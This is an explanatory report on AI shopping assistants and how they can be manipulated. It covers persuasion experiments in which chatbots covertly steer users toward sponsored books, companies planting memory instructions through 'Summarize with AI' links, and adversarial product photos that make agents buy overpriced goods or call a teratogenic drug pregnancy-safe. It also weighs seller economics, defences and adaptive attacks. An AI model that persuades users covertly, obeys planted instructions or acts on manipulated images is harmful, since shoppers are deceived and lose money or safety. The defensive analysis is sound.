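The best measurements come from Adobe, whose analytics service records visits and purchases on American retail websites. According to its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits that began with a click on a link in an AI service rose 91% from a year earlier. These visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, which implies that the average order was about 18% larger (2.03 / 1.72 ≈ 1.18).

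The AI services didn't necessarily cause these purchases. Someone who has just compared three watches in a chat is closer to buying than someone who taps an ad in a social feed, and Adobe's comparison group includes social media, email and paid search.

Adobe also leaves out the most important number, the share of visits or revenue that came from AI. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out this omission and notes that the release doesn't name the services Adobe tracked, so ChatGPT's contribution is unknown. Adobe attributes 61.1% of the day's revenue to paid search, affiliates and social media. If none of that overlaps with AI referrals, they account for at most roughly 39%, and probably far less, because that remainder also includes email, unpaid search results and people who go straight to a shop's site. Adobe also sells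 a product that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if retailers think this traffic matters.

Adobe's measure doesn't count the use of assistants inside a shop's own app, because those users are already in the shop. The only figures for these assistants come from the retailers themselves. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon gave that figure on an earnings call, for the previous 12 months, up from 350 million at the end of July. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use the assistant spend 50% more than those who don't. Frequent shoppers have more chances to try it, so some of that gap would exist even if the assistant didn't affect spending.

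Walmart makes a similar claim for its assistant, Sparky. 格隆汇's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on Walmart's November earnings call, says that American use of Sparky more than doubled in a year and that its users' baskets are 40% larger. Again, the baskets may be larger because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use Sparky.

The figures for JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, are older and second-hand. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas*, an opinion column, reports that JD's shopping guide has had more than 50 million users and handled 4.8 million sessions in the peak hours of the 2025 Singles' Day sale.

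The largest sales figures linked to AI shopping tools are forecasts. Before Cyber Week, the software company Salesforce expected AI tools to "influence" $75.8 billion of $357 billion in online sales worldwide, or about 21%, according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). "Influence" could mean anything from a completed purchase to a single question about sizes. Industry projections of American retail revenue from shopping agents in 2030 go as high as $1 trillion.

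Hundreds of millions of people have tried a shopping assistant, and those who reach a shop through one buy readily. But nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of purchases that depend on an assistant's advice.

### A short list

An assistant names only four to six products per answer, according to City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails*, another opinion column. If the answer has five places, a rise from seventh to fifth is worth much more to a seller than a rise from twentieth to tenth, which still leaves the product out of the answer.

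Sellers can pay to appear on some of these lists. Amazon sells "sponsored prompts" in its assistant, and the same column cites Amazon data showing that shoppers who click on one buy 48% more often than those who don't. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's product results as "organic and unsponsored", although it began testing labelled advertising in 2026. A seller who can't pay for a recommendation has more reason to try to manipulate one.

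### Do shoppers follow the advice?

The best evidence comes from a Princeton experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked each participant to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that showed five books per search and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

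The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
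| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The five models were about equally persuasive. When told to persuade, they praised the sponsored books, but they also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Both of these tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, this correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

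The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The researchers also tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled version, with different participants. It is safer to conclude only that most people chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

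Participants could then keep their book or trade it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had been steered towards a book valued it about as much as other participants valued theirs. After the researchers revealed the promotion, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

People may follow an assistant's advice more readily than they admit. In a Shanghai Consumer Council survey, also cited by City News Service, only 16% of 4,308 respondents believed that AI recommendations accurately matched their needs. The respondents answered through the council's social media account, so they may be more sceptical than most shoppers.

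### What the book experiment means for altered photos

Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbots to promote particular books and did not alter any pictures. An assistant that mistakes a cheap watch for a Rolex would probably praise the watch, as ChatGPT Atlas did when it called the candy watch "more premium", but it has no instructions to keep steering a shopper who hesitates. The 61.2% figure is therefore probably too high for a seller who relies on an altered photo.

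In the second row of the table, the chatbot put sponsored books first without changing their descriptions, and participants chose one 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from blind choice. That increase is statistically significant but only about a sixth of the gain from active persuasion. If an altered photo moves a product from third place to first but the assistant describes it as before, sales will probably rise only modestly. Getting an unlisted product onto the list could help more, because a shopper can't choose a product that the assistant doesn't mention.

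The participants also had little at stake. They weren't spending their own money, and because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, those books were on average as good a match as the others. Someone who pays $50 for a watch may check the advice more carefully and is more likely to return the watch if it disappoints.

None of this protects a shopper who lets a purchasing agent decide what to buy. The agent doesn't have to persuade the shopper, so a photo that changes its choice leads directly to a sale.

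### Manipulation already in use

Companies already try to influence assistants for profit. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If saved to the assistant's memory, the instruction can affect answers in later conversations. The planted recommendations that Schlarmann and Hein tested lasted only for the conversation containing the picture.

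Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, law, software and other fields, and one sold security products. Many did not need to write code, because free tools and website plug-ins add such buttons automatically. The makers of these tools market them as a way to get more citations from AI models.

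Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed a recommendation. It found that their success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Most of the examples it prints ask the assistant to cite a website, which is a different aim from getting a product bought, although the most aggressive requests did put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory.

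A much larger trade works more openly to help brands appear in AI answers. Unnamed industry reports, cited by City News Service, value the Chinese market for generative engine optimisation (GEO) at more than 4 billion yuan, or about $600 million. That figure is hard to check, and it doesn't separate honest work, such as adding missing specifications to a listing, from deception. Still, it suggests that many companies will pay to influence assistants before anyone can say precisely what that influence is worth.

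None of the studies discussed so far documents a real seller using a perturbed product photo. Microsoft's cases consist entirely of text. The photo experiments took place in laboratories, and Qian and Kang state in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* that they uploaded no altered images to live shops. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that sellers don't do it, because Microsoft could find the planted requests by searching links for words such as "remember", but a perturbed photo contains no such words and looks like any other product photo.

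### A break-even example

Suppose shoppers ask an assistant 10,000 questions a month for which a certain watch would be a possible answer. The assistant recommends the watch in 2% of its answers, and an altered photo raises this to 6%. One in ten of the additional shoppers who see the recommendation buys the watch, and the seller earns $15 on each sale. All these numbers are invented. The extra profit per month is:

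$$10{,}000 \times (0.06 - 0.02) \times 0.10 \times \$15 = \$600$$

The photo produces 400 more recommendations and 40 more sales. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Extra profit per month |
|---|---|
| None | $600 |
| The share of recommendations rises only to 2.5% | $75 |
| Shoppers ask only 500 relevant questions a month | $30 |
| A quarter of the extra buyers return the watch, at a cost of $10 each | $350 |
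| The seller earns $150 per sale | $6,000 |

The rise from 2% to 6% is the least certain of these numbers, because no experiment has measured how often an altered photo changes the assistant's answers to questions from a shop's real customers. Judging by the last row, sellers of expensive goods seem to have the most to gain, though their customers may also look more closely before buying.

Computing costs almost nothing by comparison. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports that altering one image takes about 45 seconds on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. If an hour on such a chip costs $2, one altered photo costs 2.5 cents, and the seller could make 24,000 versions for the first month's $600. But the 45 seconds don't include choosing a target or testing the results on the assistant that shoppers use. The attack also depended on knowing the page layout, and it failed on most pages when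 the model was closed.

Skilled labour costs more. If a specialist charges $3,000 to set up the attack, a seller needs five months to recover the money from one listing, and the developer may replace the model before then. A seller with 20 listings that each gain as much recovers it in about a week. The attack therefore makes more financial sense for large sellers, or for a service that alters photos for many small ones.

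The seller also risks losing the account if the marketplace discovers the alteration. Suppose this would cost $30,000 in future profit. An extra $600 a month is worth that risk only if the monthly chance of discovery is below 2%. If the account is new and worth only $1,000, the attack is worth the risk at any chance below 60%. Nobody knows the real chance, but sellers with little to lose have more reason to try.

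### Why cheap doesn't mean common

Even a profitable attack may not be worth a seller's time if another method earns more for the same effort. Most sellers would start with misleading descriptions, which were easy to produce and very effective in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

The methods also target the same shoppers, so their gains may overlap. If a misleading description has already raised the watch from 2% to 6% of recommendations, and an altered photo adds one more point, the photo is worth $150 a month instead of $600. In the ranking tests by Du and colleagues, a photo and text together did better on average than text alone, so the photo may still add something. But the seller would take on the same setup cost and the same risk to the account for a smaller gain.

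Sellers may also be unable to tell whether an altered photo works. Advertisers get a count of clicks, but a seller who changes a photo sees only total sales, which also depend on prices, seasons and rival products. Software that tracks a brand's appearances in AI answers, of the kind Adobe sells, is meant for legitimate marketing, but a dishonest seller could use it to compare an altered photo with the original.

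If assistants learn to check written claims against independent sources, altered photos will become more attractive to sellers who now rely on false claims, because the photos contain none. Ready-made tools could have an even greater effect by removing the need for a specialist, as they did for the companies that Microsoft caught. In the example, two extra sales a month would cover the cost of a service that altered photos for $20 a month.

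A seller's prospects also depend on which assistant shoppers use. Modern Retail reports that Amazon has blocked ChatGPT and Meta's shopping agent from collecting data from its site, so a seller who wants to reach Amazon's customers mostly has to influence Amazon's own assistant. One photo that worked on that assistant could reach a very large number of shoppers. But Amazon hosts the photo and runs the assistant, so it can change how the assistant processes images without anyone else's cooperation.

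## Defences in the model and in the assistant built on it

A company that runs a shopping assistant can try to repair what the model perceives in an altered photo, or it can check the model's choice before acting on it. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* compares both approaches. The test used the same 200 pages as before, on which PriceBlind tries to make the phone agent Mobile-Agent-v2 buy the expensive product instead of the cheap one:

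| Defence | Chose the expensive product under attack | Correct choice on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act and Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

The big drop comes with Verify-then-Act, which checks the price separately. Adding Robust-CLIP may help a little more, but the further drop from 12% to 9% is only six pages out of 200 (from 24 to 18) and could be chance.

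### Repairing what the model perceives

JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours. Both should remove part of a perturbation, since much of it is fine detail. JPEG compression lowered PriceBlind's success rate by only 10 points, and blurring lowered it by only 14.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* reports similar results for a stronger attack, with a budget of 16/255. Compression cut the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blur cut it to 82.5%. Adding random noise of up to 16/255 to every product photo cut it to 45.7%, but also reduced the share of clean tasks the agents completed from 100% to 58.5%.

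Robust-CLIP changes the model instead of the photo. It uses adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a training picture, δ for the change to its pixels and *L* for the model's error. The inner step searches for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Robust-CLIP trains the image encoder this way without labelled pictures, and is designed to preserve the original encoder's embeddings. AdPO has the same goal but uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

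Even AdPO, the better of the two, stopped only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Qian and Kang suspect that such training mainly protects against changes that push an embedding far in an arbitrary direction. PriceBlind instead moves the embedding towards those of ordinary cheap goods, so it doesn't look unusual. They didn't test this explanation.

The size of the change matters too. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, compared defences for LLaVA-1.5 at several budgets. The first three columns of figures give the model's score on general questions about pictures, and the last gives its score on questions about text in unaltered pictures:

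| Defence | No attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | Reading text, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 30.3% | 17.3% | 48.6% |
| Robust LLaVA variant | 68.5% | 50.0% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| AdPO | 73.6% | 37.6% | – | 35.5% |
| Frequency compression | 74.6% | 64.9% | 55.4% | 35.7% |
| SmoothShift | 75.7% | 69.8% | 61.3% | 45.8% |

In the last column, the robust variant scored only about half as well as the original on questions about text. This is a concern for shopping assistants because an agent that works from screenshots must read titles and prices, which are the best evidence against an altered photo. A defence that makes the agent worse at reading could leave it more dependent on the picture. In the PriceBlind test, at least, neither Robust-CLIP nor AdPO lowered accuracy by more than three points.

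SmoothShift grew out of tests in which Chen and colleagues shifted altered pictures by a few pixels, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the other. In one example, a shift of three pixels restored LLaVA's correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels did not. LLaVA's encoder cuts pictures into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel shift moves whole patches without changing the arrangement inside them, while a three-pixel shift changes the arrangement inside every patch.

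The toy "luxury score" from the beginning suggests why moving a picture slightly can weaken the attack. The attacker matched each small change to the weight at that pixel. If the picture moves by a pixel or two, most changes are paired with the wrong weights and largely cancel, as random noise does. SmoothShift therefore smooths each picture slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount. It needs no training and no extra runs of the model.

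SmoothShift may help less against altered product photos. In the tests shown in the table, the attacker had full access to LLaVA but didn't know that SmoothShift would process the picture. The attacks on shopping assistants already apply random transformations while computing the change to the photo, and a change that survives those will probably survive a small shift too. Chen and colleagues tested captions and questions about pictures, not buying advice.

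Other methods are meant to cancel the perturbation. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one called TTC, which uses CLIP to compute a counter-perturbation and adds it to the picture. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, TTC raised LLaVA's score on general questions from 30.3% to 41.6% at a perturbation size of 4/255, but only from 17.3% to 18.4% at 16/255.

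### Checking the price separately

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* only outlines Verify-then-Act, a defence that leaves the model's perception unchanged. Before the agent may act, separate rule-based software verifies critical constraints such as the price. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest coffee machine and the agent tries to buy one for $499, although the page also offers one for $30. The software reads both prices, checks them against the user's request, and blocks the purchase, however cheap the $499 machine looks to the model.

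The price check works much better than a repaired encoder because it only has to read and compare two numbers, which the shop normally prints outside the seller's photo. A repaired encoder has to withstand every possible change to many thousands of colour values.

Qian and Kang concede that attackers could target the text-reading software instead. If that software reads the whole screenshot, including the product photo, a seller might alter the photo so that the software reads a false price from it. A developer can prevent this by taking the price from the shop's product data.

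The check also lowered accuracy on clean pages from 96% to 88%. Some of the new mistakes are probably legitimate purchases that the software blocked. With Robust-CLIP added, the agent made mistakes on 13% of clean pages but chose the expensive product on only 9% of attacked pages, so the clean-page mistakes are unlikely to all be expensive purchases.

Whether the protection is worth the mistakes depends on how common attacks are. Let *p* be the share of pages with an altered photo. If all mistakes were equally bad, the check would break even when

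$$0.82p + 0.04(1-p) = 0.12p + 0.12(1-p)$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.10. The check would then pay off only if sellers attacked more than about one page in ten. In practice a blocked purchase usually does less harm than a wrong one, because the agent can ask the user what to do. A developer could also run the check only on expensive orders.

Other checks on an agent's behaviour did much worse. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* tested a tool that looks for instructions injected into page text, one that compares the agent's interpretation of a picture with independent captions, and one that judges whether an action is risky. The attack still succeeded in 86.5%, 90.5% and 91.9% of tests respectively. The attack needs no injected instructions, and clicking on a product during a shopping task isn't suspicious.

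The same researchers replaced the short labels that agents use to refer to items on the page, such as "A", with random codes such as "D7F3C9". This cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, about as low as with Verify-then-Act. But accuracy on clean pages fell from 100% to 15.9%, so the attack failed largely because the agent no longer worked properly. Training models to handle such codes might restore their accuracy, but the attack might then succeed more often too.

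### When no field records the quality

Software can check a price, a size or a battery life because listings have fields for them, but they have no field for whether a watch is stylish or well built. ChatGPT Atlas praised the candy watch for those two qualities. A price check would not have worked in Seip and Hein's clothing shop, which showed no prices.

One option is to replace the vague quality with specific facts. "Well built" might become a steel case, scratch-resistant glass, water resistance to 100 metres and a two-year warranty. This works better for build than for style. But the seller writes these facts too, and the models that Wen and colleagues tested often accepted false ones.

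An assistant could also choose twice, once with the photos and once with only the text. If it picks the $50 watch with the photos but the G-Shock from the text alone, it can tell the shopper that its advice depends on the photos. It shouldn't treat the difference as proof of tampering, because people buy watches and clothes partly for their looks, and honest photos will often change the choice too. None of the studies discussed here has tested this on altered product photos.

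The simplest defence may be to leave judgements of style to the shopper, who still sees the real product. An assistant can compare prices, features and reviews, then show the photos and let the shopper decide which watch looks better. A purchasing agent would be less convenient because it would have to ask before buying.

### Comparing the photo with the listing

An altered photo often makes the model identify the product as something that contradicts the listing's text. If the model identifies a watch as a Rolex, but the text gives an unknown brand and a price of $50, the mismatch is a reason for caution. Checking the photo against the text could also protect a rival's Apple Watch that the model mistakes for candy.

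A crude version would compute the similarity between the embeddings of the photo and the title, and flag low values. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) tested such a check on systems that retrieve pictures with their descriptions. The attacker falsified only the descriptions, and the scores of false and true descriptions overlapped heavily. The check has an additional weakness against altered product photos, because the attack manipulates the embedding that the check uses.

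Checking the photo with another model may not help, because that model may also identify the watch as a Rolex. Zhang and colleagues doubt that web searches would help either. When they altered a picture of Donald Trump to resemble Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

It's probably safer to make the assistant write down the brand, material and condition it perceives in each photo, and have ordinary software compare these with the listing. Zhang and colleagues suggest making models verbalise their reasoning so that users can spot a misperception. An attentive reader could notice from Grok's remark about "Air Jordan styling" that something was wrong with the altered shoe photo, but software would catch the mismatch every time the listing's brand field didn't say Nike, even when an agent shops without a user checking its output.

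The assistant should write this description before it chooses a product, as in the evidence check that worked best in Wen and colleagues' tests.

This comparison can miss an alteration that only makes the model see a more attractive watch of the same type, because the brand, category and title may all still fit.

An assistant is harder to fool when the product has words printed on it. Zhang and colleagues needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times their usual one, to make models mistake one medicine box for another. At that budget they altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models said the product was safe during pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave the right warning.

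Printed text on a product forces the attacker to make a larger, more visible change to the photo, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Models' answers often included the original text even when the attack worked, so an assistant that transcribes every printed word before it identifies the product might detect the contradiction. Relying on printed text protects medicines and packaged food better than plain T-shirts or watches, which carry few words.

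### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the success rates above come from attackers who didn't know about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence when altering the photo. If the defence is JPEG compression, for instance, the attacker looks for a change that still misleads the model after compression.

Zhang and colleagues recount how often this has worked. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to compute instead of making the model robust, and the researchers circumvented all seven. Tramèr, who is also one of the ETH researchers, and his colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020.

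Adversarial training has held up better, but according to Zhang and colleagues, it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against kinds of change it didn't cover, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) adds that such training may make a model worse at generalising to new tasks.

Another method, randomised smoothing, provides a mathematical guarantee. The model classifies many noisy copies of a picture, and if enough of the answers agree, no change below a certain size could have altered the result. But that size is typically smaller than the changes people overlook, and every copy needs another run of the model.

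Chen and colleagues tested SmoothShift against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker averaged the gradient over many random combinations of smoothing and shifting to find a change that worked for most of them. This attack partly defeated SmoothShift, and generally did more damage when it averaged over more combinations, but accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports tests against adaptive attacks. Its defence, DiffCAP, adds noise to a picture until its embedding settles, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. According to the paper, gradient approximations fail against this process and a full attack would take too long to be practical. Outsiders should test that claim before anyone relies on it, because seven defences in the 2018 group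 also depended on a gradient that was hard to compute.

A defence must also withstand repeated attempts. Suppose it stops 95% of altered photos and each attempt is independent. A seller who makes 20 versions then has a 64% chance that at least one works:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The seller can test the versions in private, as with the watch photos, so neither shoppers nor the marketplace would see the failures. Even if the defence stopped 99.9% of attempts, 1,000 versions would give the seller a 63% chance that at least one worked. Computing them would cost about $25 at the rate assumed in the break-even example.

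Real attempts are probably not independent. For example, half of all products might be immune, while each attempt on the others succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate would still be 5%, but 20 attempts would produce a working photo for only 44% of products. The share of products for which at least one altered photo works is therefore a better measure of a defence than the attack's average success rate per photo.

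### Training a recommender to resist promotion

Adversarial training has also produced large gains on recommenders, which are much smaller than commercial VLMs. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) applied it to VBPR, the recommender that Cohen and colleagues attacked, and to another recommender, MMGCN. The experiments ran on a single graphics card.

A developer can't know in advance which product a seller will promote, so the training treats every product as a possible target. Xian and colleagues found that in an ordinary attack, the image changes mainly follow the preferences of one group of customers and the text changes mainly follow those of another, so the two partly work against each other. The attack they use in training aligns the image and text changes, which makes it stronger and gives the recommender a harder case to learn from.

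They tested 100 rarely bought products from each of three Amazon datasets. The table gives the average share of customers who had the promoted product in their top 50, using the strongest attack. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the relative fall in recall, here the share of customers for whom a product they really chose appears in the top ten:

| Dataset and recommender | Before attack, no defence | After attack, no defence | After attack, with defence | Fall in recall |
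|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby goods, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.143% | 1.544% | 5% |
| Baby goods, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.520% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.026% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.041% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.038% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.032% | 8% |

In every row except the first, the defence removed nearly all of the attacker's gain. For VBPR on clothing, training with uncoordinated changes cut the share from 1.438% to 0.312%, and coordinating the changes lowered it to 0.038%, close to the level before the attack. The defence also makes recommendations worse for everyone, including customers who never encounter an altered product.

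However, Xian and colleagues altered embeddings rather than photos. Their training allowed changes of up to 10% of an embedding's length, which keeps its cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. A perturbed photo can probably move an embedding much further, since one made six models prefer a $50 watch to a G-Shock. But a seller can't produce every possible embedding by changing pixels, so in that respect the test was harder than a real attack.

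The attacker's program also took only ten steps, compared with 100 per round in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Before a shop could rely on the defence, it would need to be tested with photos and against an attacker whose program takes more steps.

### Asking whether a photo is altered

When Zhang and colleagues showed models a portrait next to its altered copy and asked which one had been manipulated, every model chose correctly. An assistant could run a similar check before giving advice. But the test was easy in that the prompt said one of the two pictures was altered, so a guess would have been right half the time. An assistant normally has no clean copy for comparison.

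The paper also doesn't report how often the models flag unaltered photos. Noise from a cheap camera, heavy compression or clumsy retouching might look like tampering, and if altered photos are rare, false alarms could outnumber correct detections.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered photos and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one listing in 10,000 contains an altered photo, a million listings produce:

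| | Listings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photo | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary photo | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,094** |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct, so more than 99 of every 100 sellers flagged have done nothing wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary photo in 10,500.

If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the flagged photos, about 90 altered and 100 ordinary photos would remain flagged, so 47% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, but two detectors that both look for grain would probably flag the same grainy photos.

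A developer can still use an unreliable detector if a false alarm does little harm. The assistant could respond to a flag by ignoring the photo and judging the product from its text, or by asking the shopper to look more closely. An honest seller whose photo was wrongly flagged would lose some of the benefit of a good photo, but wouldn't be accused of tampering.

### How to test a defence

The experiments so far suggest what a convincing test should include. It should use real shopping questions and record which product the assistant recommends or buys, since a restored caption doesn't guarantee restored advice. Beyond that, it needs four things:

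1. **A clean baseline.** The assistant answers each question several times with unaltered photos, with and without the defence. This reveals blocked purchases, misread prices and agents that no longer work. A further run with random noise of the same size shows whether the attack does more than make the photo grainy.
2. **Promotion and sabotage.** A defence may stop one and not the other. A price check can keep an agent from buying an overpriced coffee machine, but it won't necessarily restore the reputation of a rival's Apple Watch. The two results should stay separate.
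3. **Several models.** These should have different image encoders and include closed commercial models, because Robust-CLIP's benefit for one agent says little about another. Each should face the same products with and without the page text.
4. **An attacker who knows the defence.** The attacker should have a fixed number of attempts per product, and the result should include the share of products for which at least one attempt works.

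For the last of these, developers can start with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* describes. One of the four uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. If it beats the attacks that use gradients, the defence may be hiding the gradient without making the model more robust. AutoAttack usually targets programs that sort pictures into fixed categories, so developers would have to adapt it to shopping advice and then add an attack designed for their own defence.

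The test must also include enough pages. A few dozen are enough to distinguish a 53% success rate from 12%, but reliably distinguishing 12% from 9% would take about 1,600 pages for each defence. For Verify-then-Act, it is more urgent to test attacks on the software that reads the price, which *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* names as a possible target but does not test.

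## What marketplaces and the law can check and punish

An assistant can ignore a suspicious photo without doing much harm to anyone. But before a marketplace suspends the seller or a regulator fines them, someone should be able to show that the seller altered the photo to mislead a model. The photo looks like a routine upload, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Proving what the seller did

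The original file is the best place to start. An investigator could get the original photo of the cheap watch from the photographer, put it through the marketplace's own resizing and compression, and subtract it from the published version. The difference will be large in one small patch if the seller only removed a scratch, or a smooth tint if the seller warmed the light. A perturbation leaves small changes almost everywhere, in a pattern unrelated to anything a retoucher would want to fix.

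The investigator can then test what those changes do. They make 1,000 copies of the original with random noise of the same size, and measure how close each copy's embedding comes to that of a Rolex photo. If a random change had a chance *p* of matching the seller's photo, the chance that no copy matches it would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. If no copy matches, random damage is therefore a poor explanation. An investigator who tried hundreds of luxury products before settling on the Rolex must run the same search on the noisy copies, because almost any photo will resemble something on a long list.

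This would show that somebody computed the change, but not who did it or why. Some artists protect their work with tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which make small computed changes to hinder AI models that train on the pictures. Invisible watermarks also alter pixels. A seller may have bought the photo from an agency without knowing it had been altered. These explanations become less plausible if the change makes a $50 watch look more like a Rolex to an AI model, and much less plausible if changes in the same seller's other photos also make the products look more like luxury brands.

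The seller's own records could prove that a photo was altered to influence AI assistants. They might include dozens of versions of the photo with a score for each, or an invoice from a service that promises better results with AI assistants. The assistant developer's logs might also show forty queries from one account, all with the question "Which watch should I buy?" and nearly identical pictures. The marketplace won't see those queries unless it also runs the assistant. If an attacker tests the photos only on public models, the developer's logs won't contain any such queries.

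Marketplaces can preserve evidence by keeping each photo as the seller uploaded it, because a compressed copy loses some of the detail that an investigator would need. They should not suspend a seller on the basis of an automated flag alone, since most flagged sellers may be honest, but should ask the seller for the original photo.

### What a signature establishes

A signed record of a photo's history would make some of this easier. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Amazon and Google, publishes a standard for such records. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it together with a description of how the picture was made. If anyone changes a single colour value by one step, the hash no longer matches. Programs that edit the photo later can add their own signed entries, such as "cropped"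 or "colours adjusted".

A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, so a seller could alter a photo, sign the result, and still have a valid signature. The record is most informative when it goes back to a trusted camera and lists every edit, because a marketplace could then repeat those edits on the original and see whether they produce the published photo.

Zhang and colleagues mention a hypothetical solution, cryptographic checks that tie a picture to the device that captured it. One system they cite, VerITAS, is meant to prove that a published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits. If a marketplace permitted only cropping and resizing, a seller could not produce this proof for a perturbed photo. But sellers also could not produce it for many honest photos, since they routinely replace backgrounds, combine several shots or use computer-generated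 images. A missing provenance record is also weak evidence of tampering, because many websites strip this information when they process uploads.

Signatures are probably more useful against sabotage. If Apple signs its official photo of the Apple Watch, an assistant can prefer that copy to an unsigned one from a reseller. The signature identifies the picture Apple wanted shoppers and models to see, though it isn't evidence that the watch is better than the Samsung. A small, unfamiliar brand gains less from signing its photos, and the seller of the cheap watch can sign an accurate photo even though the watch is bad.

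### Rules written for human eyes

Amazon's image rules require photos that accurately represent the product. The main image must have a pure white background and no added text or logos. A perturbed photo of the cheap watch could appear to satisfy these rules, because they concern what a shopper sees.

Amazon's general rules for sellers require them to give accurate information to Amazon as well as to customers, and forbid them to misuse Amazon's services or damage another seller's listings. The rules don't mention photos that mislead Amazon's assistant, but Amazon could reasonably apply them to such photos. According to PPC Land, Amazon's newer Agent Policy has required AI agents to identify themselves since March 2026, so it covers shoppers' software rather than sellers' photos.

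OpenAI's product feed specification lists the details and images merchants should supply. The company's usage policies, which forbid fraud and scams, apply to a seller who tests altered photos through an OpenAI account, but they are harder to apply to a seller who has no account and whose website the assistant visits.

Google's spam policies for web search come closer to covering altered photos. They cover attempts to manipulate its search systems as well as to deceive users, and they ban "cloaking", or showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. A photo altered to mislead an AI assistant has much the same purpose, but the search engine and the visitor receive the same file. A marketplace could close this gap by banning images altered so that automated systems interpret them as showing a materially different product. The word "materially" would still allow watermarks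 and artists' protective tools.

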